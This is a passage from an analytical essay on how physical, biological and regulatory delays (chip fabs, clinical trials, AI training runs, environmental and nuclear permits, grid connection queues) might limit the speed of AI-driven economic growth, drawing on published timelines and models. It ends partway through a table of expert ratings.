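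Chips are the more serious worry. One reader of the series thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be tricky with current technology. The industry is very complex and has long lead times, and the reader thought the outcome would depend on whether a huge increase in spending could make up for that. The reader found it very plausible that chips would become the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not the first, but doubted that they would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* allows that AI could do a chip factory's engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and train its technicians quickly, but argues that strong physical and operational constraints would remain.

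Binder, who comments under the name djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to hold back the whole economy, and that a growing economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. The delay equation supports this for steady growth. If chip factories took two years longer to build than everything else and the economy grew at a rate of 0.68 a year, it would have to commit about four times as much to new chip factories as it would without the delay, which it could manage because the industry is small.

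Spending more doesn't help much at the start, because a chip factory that opens in two years can't produce chips before then. Binder also says that the first part of the series is about how fast an economy could grow once it is arranged for growth, not how fast today's economy could expand. Binder's reply also assumes that AI needs roughly as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, Binder accepts that delays could slow growth considerably, though probably not for long.

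Binder had not studied chips in detail and conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. The data make this quite likely. The tables show what each of 398 industries buys, but the records of buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broader groups, so each industry is assigned its group's figure. A chip factory, among the most expensive buildings in the world, therefore gets the same capital per dollar of sales as a computer assembly plant. The calculation also treats all chips as interchangeable, so old and simple ones can replace the most advanced. The objection remains open, at least for the first few doublings.

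### Possible or likely?

Vasco Grilo raised a broader doubt when reposting Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right as a description of the method. A maximum self-reproduction rate is how fast an economy could grow if everyone reinvested and machines could do every job, and input-output tables contain no information about whether either condition will be met.

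Binder's essay for a general audience does argue that sufficiently capable AI is likely to lead to the explosion. Binder expects competition to force countries and firms to reinvest, because any that consumed more would soon fall behind. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. Regulation could slow the build-out, but stopping it would require every country to refuse enormous profits. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

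These are arguments about politics and incentives, and readers can reject them while accepting the growth rates. The last argument is also weaker for waiting than for labour, because extra workers don't shorten a wait.

### Where the lags are zero

The most important limitation here is that Binder's list of lags omits services, electricity, robots and computing. Omitting services is roughly correct for a cleaning contract or a bank transfer. Omitting electricity is also correct, because the time needed to build and commission a power plant appears elsewhere in the model. Robots and computing have no lag of their own, though some of their parts do.

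The model uses a 60-day delay for farming, far less than winter wheat needs, and an even shorter one in its fast scenario. This error hardly affects the headline result, because an economy that makes only capital goods buys very little food. For the same reason, the model can't be used to estimate how delays in medicines, housing or other things people consume would affect their standard of living. A fast result would show that factories and power plants could double every year, but it wouldn't show that the supply of everything people want could grow that fast.

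Some of the numbers also rest on little evidence. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimated how much engineers could reduce the cost of each type of equipment, without data on actual redesigns. These estimates raise the combined growth rate only from 1.28 to 1.41, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. Binder says AI helped heavily with the appendices, which include the sources for the lags, so the individual lags deserve some caution. But the two-lag table gives broadly the same answer over a wide range of values.

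The series does not include research as a source of growth. Its first part holds technology fixed, and the later parts add improvements without accounting for the time needed to develop them. The one-year doubling time is more credible because it doesn't depend on any discovery, but the model also leaves out delays from clinical trials, materials tests and AI training runs. *The Industrial Explosion* points out that some kinds of technological progress might have to wait for the physical build-out, because researchers need the new infrastructure for their experiments. A forecast that relies on new technology to shorten the doubling time from a year to a few weeks would have to add those waits, and data on purchases between industries don't show how long they are.

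## Observed waiting times in drug development and AI training

Clinical trials and AI training runs are the most cited examples of slow research in this debate, and there are records of how long both took. The recorded times also include a lot of avoidable waiting, such as slow recruitment and idle months between trials.

### About ten years from first volunteer to approval

Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. For successful drugs in 2011–2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the three phases at 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years and the regulatory process at 1.3 years, for a total of 10.5 years.

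More recent figures from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them, are similar. Its *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years for 2025. An IQVIA executive's article in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), puts the 2024 figure at 8.9 years. But IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put it at 9.3, so small changes from year to year probably mean little.

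In *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023) found somewhat shorter times for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time from the application to begin human testing to approval was 8.3 years for drugs that used none of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development and 7.0 years for drugs that used at least one.

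FDA review is a fairly small part of drug development time. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the median review took 26.6 months before late 1992, when the agency began charging companies fees to pay for reviewers, and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. Human biology did not change between those periods, so applications probably spent most of the earlier review time waiting for reviewers.

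### Where the months go

Slides from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2026) use Tufts University data to divide trials into stages. For Phase III trials in 2021–2024, they appear to show 208 days to set up a trial, 1,113 days with patients in it, and 62 days to close it. The slides label the middle stage "enrollment", but it presumably includes treatment and follow-up, because it is much longer than other estimates of recruitment.

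The slides count in business days, which would make a Phase III trial last 5.3 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.3 years above, and calendar days would give a more plausible 3.8 years. Either way, about 15% of the time goes to set-up, 80% to patients and 5% to closing. For Phase II, the shares are about 18%, 77% and 5%.

Set-up means choosing hospitals, signing contracts and getting ethical approval, none of which has a minimum duration set by biology. It has also become slower, going from 142 days in 2011–2015 to 204 days in 2021–2024 for Phase II trials. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD Survey Finds Study Startup Cycles Remain Inefficient for New Sites* (2018) reported an average of five to six months, and sites new to a company took 28% longer than sites it had used before.

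Trial recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Companies also spend time between trials deciding whether to continue and preparing the next phase. IQVIA found that these gaps totaled 17 months per drug in 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025.

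The table combines these figures into a rough timeline for one successful drug, totaling 10.5 years, or 126 months. The phase lengths add up to this total, so they must include the gaps, and 17 months are subtracted from Phases I and II to account for them. Set-up and closing times are based on the Tufts proportions, and recruitment time on IQVIA's figure. The rest of Phases II and III is counted as treatment and follow-up.

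| Part of the timeline | Months | Biological minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, all parts | 19 | 3 |
| Phase II set-up | 6 | 0 |
| Phase II recruitment | 16 | 0 |
| Phase II treatment and follow-up | 10 | 10 |
| Phase II closing and paperwork | 2 | 0 |
| Phase III set-up | 6 | 0 |
| Phase III recruitment | 16 | 0 |
| Phase III treatment and follow-up | 16 | 16 |
| Phase III closing and paperwork | 2 | 0 |
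| Gaps between trials | 17 | 0 |
| Application and review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 29 |

The three-month figure for Phase I is a guess. Researchers usually try a low dose on a few people, watch for side effects, and only then give the next group a higher dose, so the groups can't all start at once.

On these figures, the elapsed-time share is 23%. By Amdahl's law, the drug could reach patients at most 4.3 times as fast, in about two and a half years. If everything except the biological part went ten times as fast, the drug would take 3.2 years to reach patients. Leaving a ten-month review in place would lower the maximum speedup from 4.3 to 3.2.

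The estimate of 26 months for treatment and follow-up is probably too high for a typical drug, because it is a remainder and so also includes any slack that the other rows missed. Some older evidence of slack appears in Applied Clinical Trials' *Cycle Time Reduction Remains Elusive*, which describes a study by the consultancy KMR Group. The study found that Phase III trials had become 55% longer since 2005–07. Longer treatment was a major cause, but a large increase remained after KMR allowed for it.

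The disease affects the greatest possible speedup more than any of these adjustments do. If a drug clears an infection in two weeks, the biological minimum for all three phases is about four months, and the greatest possible speedup is around 25-fold. If Phase III has to follow each patient for five years, the whole timeline lengthens to 14 years and the greatest possible speedup falls to 2.3-fold.

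### Asking a question with a quicker answer

How long treatment and follow-up take depends partly on what the trial measures. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, a company can measure something that changes early, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Wong and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval took a median of 4.9 years from the start of human testing to the final application, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no special programme.

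Part of the difference reflects the kinds of drugs companies put through the programme, many of which are for cancer. Among the 22 drugs for heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol, the ones in expedited programmes took longer, though with so few drugs this could easily be chance.

A few drugs go much faster. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* finds that drugs for rare diseases typically take 7.2 years from first trial to application, but adagrasib, a cancer drug with accelerated approval, took 2.9 years. That is close to the table's minimum of two and a half years for an average drug, even though adagrasib's developers had no superhuman AI.

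Accelerated approval moves some of the waiting to after the launch, since companies still have to run studies to confirm that the drug helps. Patients wait just as long to learn whether it works, but the delay matters less for the economy because people are already buying and using the drug.

### Effects of AI so far

AI has so far changed which drugs enter trials more than how long the trials last. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) compared drugs from small companies that had used AI with drugs from similar companies that hadn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the drugs in the AI group succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than in the comparison group. The two groups had similar success rates in Phase II, and too few drugs had completed Phase III to compare.

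Roland found no sign that AI had sped up drug development overall, and development became slower in 2025. The group of companies was small, and most had used AI to design molecules, which happens before the period measured in the table. A higher success rate still raises throughput, even if each drug takes ten years.

Companies are also trying AI on set-up, finding patients, and the gaps between trials. Going by the table, eliminating the gaps would make the process 1.16 times as fast, and also making recruitment in Phases II and III instant would make it 1.6 times as fast. IQVIA's executive regards both as large opportunities, but IQVIA sells services to shorten them.

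Recruitment could also get slower. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that the supply of volunteers is limited and that treatments tailored to narrower groups of patients would split it further. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs for a disease and the same patients had to supply all the trials, recruitment for each trial could stretch from 16 months to 13 years, with the extra wait caused by a shortage of patients rather than by biology.

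### The Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to a first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised emergency use nine months later, on 18 December. Full approval, the fairer comparison with the timeline above, came on 31 January 2022, a little over 22 months after the first dose. The 126 months in the table is more than five times as long.

Most of the time saved came from starting steps before earlier ones had finished. Phase III began 19 weeks after the first injection, while researchers were still following the Phase I volunteers. Moderna made doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, with the US government carrying much of the financial risk, and the FDA reviewed data as they arrived. Recruiting about 30,000 people took only three months because Covid-19 was widespread and many people wanted to take part.

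*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical lengths of 5.4, 5.4 and 2.7 years for the three phases of rare-disease drug development. These add up to 13.5 years, but the typical total is only 7.2 years, so companies probably already overlap the phases.

The body's response to the vaccine was no faster. Volunteers had to wait four weeks between doses, and the FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half of them. These two waits made up about 88 of the 277 days to emergency authorisation, or 32%. Even with instant recruitment and paperwork, the programme could not have been much more than three times as fast without a change to the dosing schedule or the safety rule.

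The trial also needed people to catch the disease. It recorded 196 cases, 185 of them among the 15,000 or so volunteers who received a placebo. If infections had been a tenth as common, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers or roughly ten times as long to record the same number. Enrolling more volunteers can therefore shorten a trial that depends on cases occurring at a steady rate.

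Enrolling more patients to shorten a trial works much less well for slow diseases. Suppose a drug gradually slows a patient's decline, and a trial of 300 people can detect the benefit after two years. After two months the benefit is only a twelfth as large. The number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the benefit's size, so a two-month trial would need about 43,000. That is conceivable for a common disease but not for a rare one. If the drug does nothing in its first two months, a trial of that length will fail however many people join it.

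The vaccine developers also had a head start, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the mRNA method before the first injection. The 22 months include none of that time.

### How long it takes to train a model

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) identify training runs as the most significant slow experiments in AI research and note that a run can take three months or more. They found no direct evidence on how much such processes would hold back progress once AI does the research.

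Their main forecast does not address the question. They use estimates of how software progress responds to research effort to calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about 17 months. By then, the efficiency of AI software would be doubling about every 12 days. A three-month training run would span at least seven doublings, so a new model would finish training with methods over a hundred times less efficient than the latest ones. Something would have to change, most likely the length of the run.

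Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts the gap between one leading model and the next at one to two years. If three months of that is training and no other work overlaps with it, a crude estimate of training's share of the elapsed time is 13% to 25%. Development could then be at most four to eight times faster, even if all other work took no time. This share is close to the figure for the average drug, but it is much less reliable because a developer can choose how long a training run lasts.

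Epoch AI found that training time across 38 leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months do not make sense, because a developer aiming for a given release date would do better to start later with better chips and methods, despite having less time to use them. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, which makes g about 1.4 per year and the best length 8.6 months.

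The same formula gives a training run of about a month if algorithms improve ten times faster. Training runs are therefore long partly because progress is slow, and developers would have good reason to shorten them as progress sped up.

Developers could shorten training runs by giving up some quality. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining slows acceleration. It assumes that if retraining took no time, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Because retraining does take time, a sixth doubling has to go into halving the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

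That estimate assumes runs have been getting shorter all along. The same note includes a simple simulation in which researchers suddenly automate AI research while runs still last 100 days. In one version, software takes 16 months instead of five to reach the point where the equations go to infinity. If runs last 30 days at the start, it takes ten months. Forethought calls the note rough, and the infinity is an artefact, but the threefold difference shows that the delay matters most if automation arrives before anyone has prepared for it.

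Another way to avoid the wait for a new model is to improve an existing one. Developers can train it further on particular skills, give it better tools, or find cheaper ways to run it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that such changes take far less time than training a new model, and predicts that developers will use the quickest kinds of improvement first and move to slower ones as those run out. Chan and colleagues list both approaches and say it is unclear how much either can achieve.

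Neither method can probably reduce training time below some minimum, because some steps in a training run have to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that only technological advances, such as faster chips, would shorten these steps. According to Ord, growth would stop being faster than exponential at roughly the point where the loop can't get any shorter. Nobody has published a good estimate of where that point is for AI research.

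### From a faster project to a larger economy

The time saved by running a trial in three years instead of ten is not enough to calculate the effect on GDP. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's new drugs permanently raise GDP by 0.1%. If companies cut development time from ten years to five and start as many drugs each year as before, the last of the slow drugs and the first of the fast ones arrive together for five years, and the annual contribution doubles to 0.2%. It then returns to 0.1%. GDP ends up about 0.5% higher than it would have been, but afterwards it grows no faster.

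The number of projects under way may then change. The IQVIA Institute counts 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025. If each takes ten years to develop, about 790 eventual successes are in development at any time, along with many more drugs that will fail. Halving the time halves that number and frees staff and hospitals to work on other drugs. If companies use them to start twice as many equally good programmes, the contribution stays at 0.2% a year. But each programme still needs its own patients, and some diseases may not have enough patients for twice as many.

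The effect is larger when each project has to wait for the previous one to finish. If every round of research takes ten years and makes a treatment 20% better, the treatment improves by 1.8% a year. With five-year rounds, it improves by 3.7% a year for as long as the rounds continue. Drug research is partly sequential. Most trials of different drugs don't depend on one another, but scientists learn from failures what to try next.

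The 0.1% is the hardest of these numbers to replace with a real estimate, because GDP counts drug sales and the work that healthier people do but leaves out most of what health is worth to them. A medicine that gave every retired person two more good years might add little to GDP, even though few people would consider it a minor invention.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model the growth rate of knowledge as the number of scientists multiplied by their productivity. That productivity is the product of their productivity at four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They warn that clinical trials could hold back the whole process. But because the model multiplies the stages together, a tenfold increase in productivity at having ideas makes science ten times as productive even if testing doesn't improve. The durations of successive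 stages add, so a model that included time would give a much smaller gain for a drug whose trials still took eight years.

AI research is closer to the case where projects must be done one after another, because each model helps to build the next. Whether a larger automated workforce can overcome this depends on how fast researchers improve their methods of dividing up the work. Trammell shows that growth could still be explosive if these methods improve quickly enough, but could settle into ordinary exponential growth if they don't. The relevant number has "barely been studied", and Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing how much faster they progress.

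In Forethought's simulation, retraining adds 11 months. If that delay only postpones a boom in which the economy grows 30% a year, GDP at any given date during the boom is about 20% lower than it would have been without the delay, but it grows at the same rate.

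## Permits and approvals as waiting time that law could shorten

Binder's fast scenario leaves out regulatory time because governments could abolish it. Dourado and Cowen expect it to keep causing delays because governments have mostly left it in place. It makes sense to include regulatory time in a forecast but not in an estimate of what is physically possible.

Even a forecast that assumes today's laws stay in place shouldn't count the whole wait for a permit as irreducible delay. If a permit takes three years and the law requires a wait of at least 30 days, only those 30 days are irreducible. The rest is mostly time spent on work, disputes, and applications waiting for review.

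### How long approvals take

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement when a project they build, fund or permit is likely to have significant environmental effects. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of these statements. The median time from public notice to final statement was 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Over the whole period, agencies finished 118 statements within a year and another 424 within two, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

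Most projects never need a lengthy federal environmental review. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews took the lightest form, which agencies complete in days or weeks. Around 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, where federal review usually doesn't apply. But the review count gives a rooftop repair the same weight as a giant transmission line, so the slow reviews probably cover much more than 9% of the investment.

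A new power plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies what new equipment the connection would require and who should pay for it. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that the median time from connection request to commercial operation rose from 22 months for plants finished in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association, puts the 2025 figure at 60 months. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. Which regions report dates varies from year to year, so it is too early to call this decline a trend.

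The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors, often in two steps. Until 2025, the NRC allowed 36 months to review a construction permit and 42 months for the operating licence of a conventional reactor. That adds up to six and a half years, in line with the six to seven years that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) reported for both steps.

Recent reviews have been much quicker. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the permit two years later, according to its *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026). The review of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactor at Clinch River took 14 months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). Neither plant can run until it gets an operating licence.

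### What fills the time

Legal minimums explain very little of these waits. The Council on Environmental Quality's regulations required agencies to wait at least 30 days after a final impact statement before deciding, which is about 3% of the 2.5 years that the median project took from notice to decision in 2021–2024. Agencies typically took 2.8 months at that stage anyway. Even the 30-day minimum had a weak legal basis. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations, according to Holland & Knight's *Permitting Reform in Action*. The time limits that Congress and the president have added recently are maximums.

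Working time is also short at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the one place with good records. The 803 changes to reactor licences it lists took a median of 9.6 months, but the median amount of staff work was 184 hours, which one person could do in under five weeks. For 432 requests for relief from a technical requirement, the medians were 7.2 months and 80 hours, or two weeks' work. Some of the remaining time goes to applicants answering questions, and a few steps can't start until others finish, but most of it seems to be spent waiting for someone to work on the application.

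Nobody can do the same calculation for environmental reviews, because agencies have not consistently recorded when they stopped work. A review that paused for four years while the developer looked for money counts as a long review. Some environmental work has a minimum duration, since a survey of birds that pass through in spring has to wait for spring. Such waits could plausibly add a year to some reviews, but they can't explain a 13-year review.

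Legal challenges can add to the waiting time. Opponents can sue over the decision that follows an impact statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*, so the official medians end before any lawsuit starts. In nuclear licensing, challenges are heard inside the agency, in hearings that often took years. The hearings also tended to begin only after the staff had finished their technical review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) traces many of the slowest steps in licensing to procedural choices like this one, which the commission can change.

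Grid connection is the closest to a pure queue, but the 55 months include a lot besides the operator's studies. Among plants finished in 2024, the median time from signing a connection agreement to starting up was 35 months, up from 11 months in 2007. Rand and colleagues blame the especially long waits in California largely on finding buyers for the power, getting other permits, and waiting for transmission lines. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, similarly says that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

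### How far the waits have shrunk

| Approval | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement, median | 3.6 years (2019) | 2.2 years (2024) |
| NRC target for a reactor construction permit | 36 months | 18 months |
| NRC target for a conventional reactor's operating licence | 42 months | 18 months |
| Safety review of TerraPower's reactor | 27 months planned | 18 months taken |
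| Contested nuclear hearing | Often years | 6 to 12 months (target) |
| Grid connection, request to operation, median | 36 months (2015) | 55 months (2024) |

The largest changes are in nuclear licensing. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Congress had already set a 25-month deadline the year before, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The commission's new targets are on average about 47% shorter than the old ones. Its *Licensing Efficiencies* lists six completed reviews, each of which finished one to nine months early.

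The comparison makes the reform look somewhat better than it is, because the agency set the schedules that it beat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also measures its 18 months only from accepting an application to finishing the safety evaluation, whereas the deadline in the president's order covers everything from the first required step to the final decision. TerraPower's 18-month review was part of a 24-month process and followed years of preparatory work with the regulator, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The Tennessee Valley Authority had held an early permit for its site since 2019. A deadline can shorten the official review partly by shifting work to before the review starts.

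Still, much of the time saving seems real, and much of it comes from running steps in parallel. Under a rule from October 2026, hearings start as soon as the agency accepts that an objection deserves one, while the technical review continues. The safety standards stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The agency can also choose a lighter review. For four reactors at a chemical plant in Texas, it wrote a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement and finished in under 12 months, Power Magazine reports.

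Evidence on the environmental deadlines is weaker. A 2023 law required agencies to finish impact statements within two years, or three for extraordinarily complex projects. About 41% of the statements finished in 2024 took two years or less, the same share as in 2022. Most of them began before the law, so the deadlines may still work. The median review time has fallen, but the Council on Environmental Quality acknowledges that it covers only finished reviews, so a review that has run for ten years doesn't affect it until the agency completes it.

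Comparing states better shows how much of the grid delay is a choice. In Texas, projects that have applied since 2010 took an average of about 23 months to sign a connection agreement. Elsewhere, projects asking for the most similar kind of connection took about 35. Texas lets a plant connect without first upgrading the wider network and cuts the plant's output when the lines are full. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a fact sheet for a bill that would spread this approach, says Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. It also says Texas added 43 gigawatts of capacity in 2020–2024, against 18 in PJM, an eastern grid twice as big. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Texas has cheap land and plenty of sun and wind, which must account for some of the difference in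 capacity added. Its developers also accept the risk of having their output cut in exchange for connecting sooner.

### Growth can lengthen the wait

Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year and can review them all. Applications then double every year, while the law, the agency's capacity and the work each review takes stay the same. Over the next three years the agency receives 1,400 applications and reviews 300, leaving a backlog of 1,100 that would take 11 years to clear.

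Queues to connect to the US grid grew by 20% to 40% a year from 2019 to 2023, according to Interconnection.fyi. The grid operator PJM became so overloaded that in 2022 it stopped reviewing new requests until 2026, and other operators postponed their application windows. The economy was growing at ordinary rates during this period. If AI doubled industrial output every year, the number of applications would presumably rise much faster.

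AI could also review applications. The American Public Power Association reports that grid operators are adopting AI software for their studies. NRC staff use AI tools to look up precedents and compare documents. If reviewing capacity doubles along with applications, the wait doesn't grow. The paperwork part of the queue is therefore probably temporary, provided that agencies let AI do the reviews and the law allows it.

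Public opposition is harder to remove through automation. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news outlet Capital B, and faster building would make all three worse.

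A developer can't wait out a ban, but finding another town and starting again also takes time. With 41 votes in a country of many thousands of municipalities, there are plenty of other towns for now. An industry that needed twice as many sites every year would run out of willing towns sooner.

Binder gives the usual reply that competition between countries will gradually weaken the rules. Companies can likewise take their factories to whichever state approves them fastest. The nuclear reforms fit this argument fairly well. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that power demand is surging, partly from data centres, and that the administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

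Approval rules can also be slow to loosen. Congress's nuclear reform became law in July 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman expects to be rewriting rules until well into 2027. So even when the government wants faster approvals and both parties are unhappy with slow building, changing one agency's procedures takes around three years. In Binder's model of the transition, three years is a large part of the time the economy needs for its first doubling.

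Competition also puts pressure mainly on national governments and companies. The people who voted in November would have breathed the exhaust from a data centre near their homes and received very little of the national advantage. Developers could pay them more, and could afford to in a boom. It therefore seems likely that national rules would loosen under strong competitive pressure, while local refusals would last longer and cost more to overcome.

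### What the reviews protect

Removing a review saves time but may also remove a benefit people wanted. NEPA exists so that officials and the public know how a project will affect its surroundings before anyone commits to it. Grid studies identify the upgrades a new plant needs and determine who pays for them. Reactor reviews are meant to find dangerous design mistakes before the reactor is built.

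Critics and the regulator disagree about whether the nuclear reforms have kept that benefit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners used to hold a compulsory hearing near the end of each review. The agency has moved it to the early stages, when it says public input is most useful. In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*, the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects that the hearing now takes place before the safety review exists, so it can no longer independently check whether the staff did the review properly. The group has a point about that check, although opponents can still ask for a contested hearing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders have compromised the regulator's independence. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies this and says the agency will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

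Fast growth makes delays more harmful, but it also makes catching mistakes more valuable. Suppose a design has a fault that shows up after two years of operation. If the number of plants doubles every year, four times as many will have the fault by the time anyone sees it. Some regulatory waiting provides operating experience that takes calendar time to gain, and a government could waive the wait only by going without that experience.

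### Three trillion dollars in the queue

The amount of investment waiting for approval seems to measure how much of the economy regulation holds up. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Record Amounts of Zero-Carbon Electricity Generation and Storage Now Seeking Grid Interconnection* (2022) valued the 1,400 gigawatts then waiting to connect to the grid at over $2 trillion. At the same price per gigawatt, the 2,061 gigawatts waiting at the end of 2025 would be worth about $2.9 trillion, or 9% of a year's GDP.

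Proposals worth $2.9 trillion are waiting for a grid connection. That equals 9% of one year's GDP, but it overstates the share of the economy that is waiting, because the proposals have built up over several years and developers abandon most of them. Only 13% of the capacity that applied in 2000–2020 was running by the end of 2025, and many developers file several requests in the hope that one works out. At that rate, the current proposals would lead to about $380 billion of building, or 0.2% of GDP a year if spread over five years. The roughly 50 gigawatts that came online in 2025 also come to about 0.2% of GDP at the same price per gigawatt.

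Even the 0.2% measures spending on power plants, not the output lost while waiting for them. If the plants now coming online at 50 gigawatts a year had all done so two years sooner, the country would have about 100 gigawatts more generating capacity today, an increase of about 8%. That may be a better measure of the delay's effect, though it assumes the same projects would have gone ahead.

The effect on growth also depends on when in a project the wait occurs. Developers usually get permission before they start building, so if they know what they will want to build, they can apply 18 months early and tie up little more than land and legal fees. At the growth rate of 0.66 a year in Binder's input-output model, they would need to apply for about 2.7 times as many sites as they were breaking ground on that day. If permits tied up steel and machinery as construction does, adding 18 months to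 a six-month lag for structures would cut growth in the model to 0.48 a year.

An approval wait that developers can plan for would therefore do little to slow an economy already growing steadily, as long as agencies could approve more projects each year. The wait would matter much more at the start of a boom, when developers had not applied early, and for new kinds of plant whose designs did not exist 18 months before.

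## Expert judgements of how far research can be compressed

Forecasters have records of how long past trials and reviews took, but they have to rely on judgement to estimate how long these would take with far more capable AI. Most estimate how much faster research could go rather than how much of its time is irreducible delay, so readers have to infer the irreducible share from the estimated speedup.

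### Nine tasks and eight researchers

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publishing the paper. They class one task, carrying out the experiment, as physical and the other eight as cognitive. The cognitive tasks include ethics approval and peer review, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people.

To estimate how much AI could speed up each kind of task, the team collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very large. They took twofold as the speedup current AI can achieve, and for future AI they chose 25-fold for physical tasks and 100-fold for cognitive ones.

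The high figures are probably better evidence of what is possible for some tasks than of what a whole project would achieve. Three of the 12 physical speedups come from one robotic system for engineering proteins. In real use, the system took six months to finish a project that would normally take six to 12. Its developers thought better planning could cut that to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. The sample counts each projection as a separate speedup. Another entry comes from a PhD student who reported repeating years of work in a week.

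Suppose that a project's time is split evenly between physical and cognitive work, and that AI reaches the high figures of a 25-fold speedup for physical work and 100-fold for cognitive work. The physical half shrinks to 2% of the original duration and the cognitive half to 0.5%, so the project goes 40 times as fast. If 5% of the original time can't shrink and the rest is split evenly between the two kinds of work, the project takes about 7.4% of its original time, a speedup of about 14-fold. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise the speedup above 20-fold.

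The team also sent an online questionnaire to biomedical researchers who had led or coordinated a study in a high-impact journal, and eight answered. Their projects took 72 months on average, including 20 for experiments and 14 for publication. At the high speeds, the average project would take 1.3 months if nothing were fixed, a 55-fold speedup. If a quarter of the experimental time were fixed, as in the team's hypothetical three-year project, it would take about six months, a 12-fold speedup. The team didn't ask respondents how much of the time was fixed, although the speedup depends heavily on it.

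It did ask the researchers to rate 12 things that might limit the speedup. The table counts their ratings for six of them.

| Possible limit | Crucial | Major | Moderate | Minor | Insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
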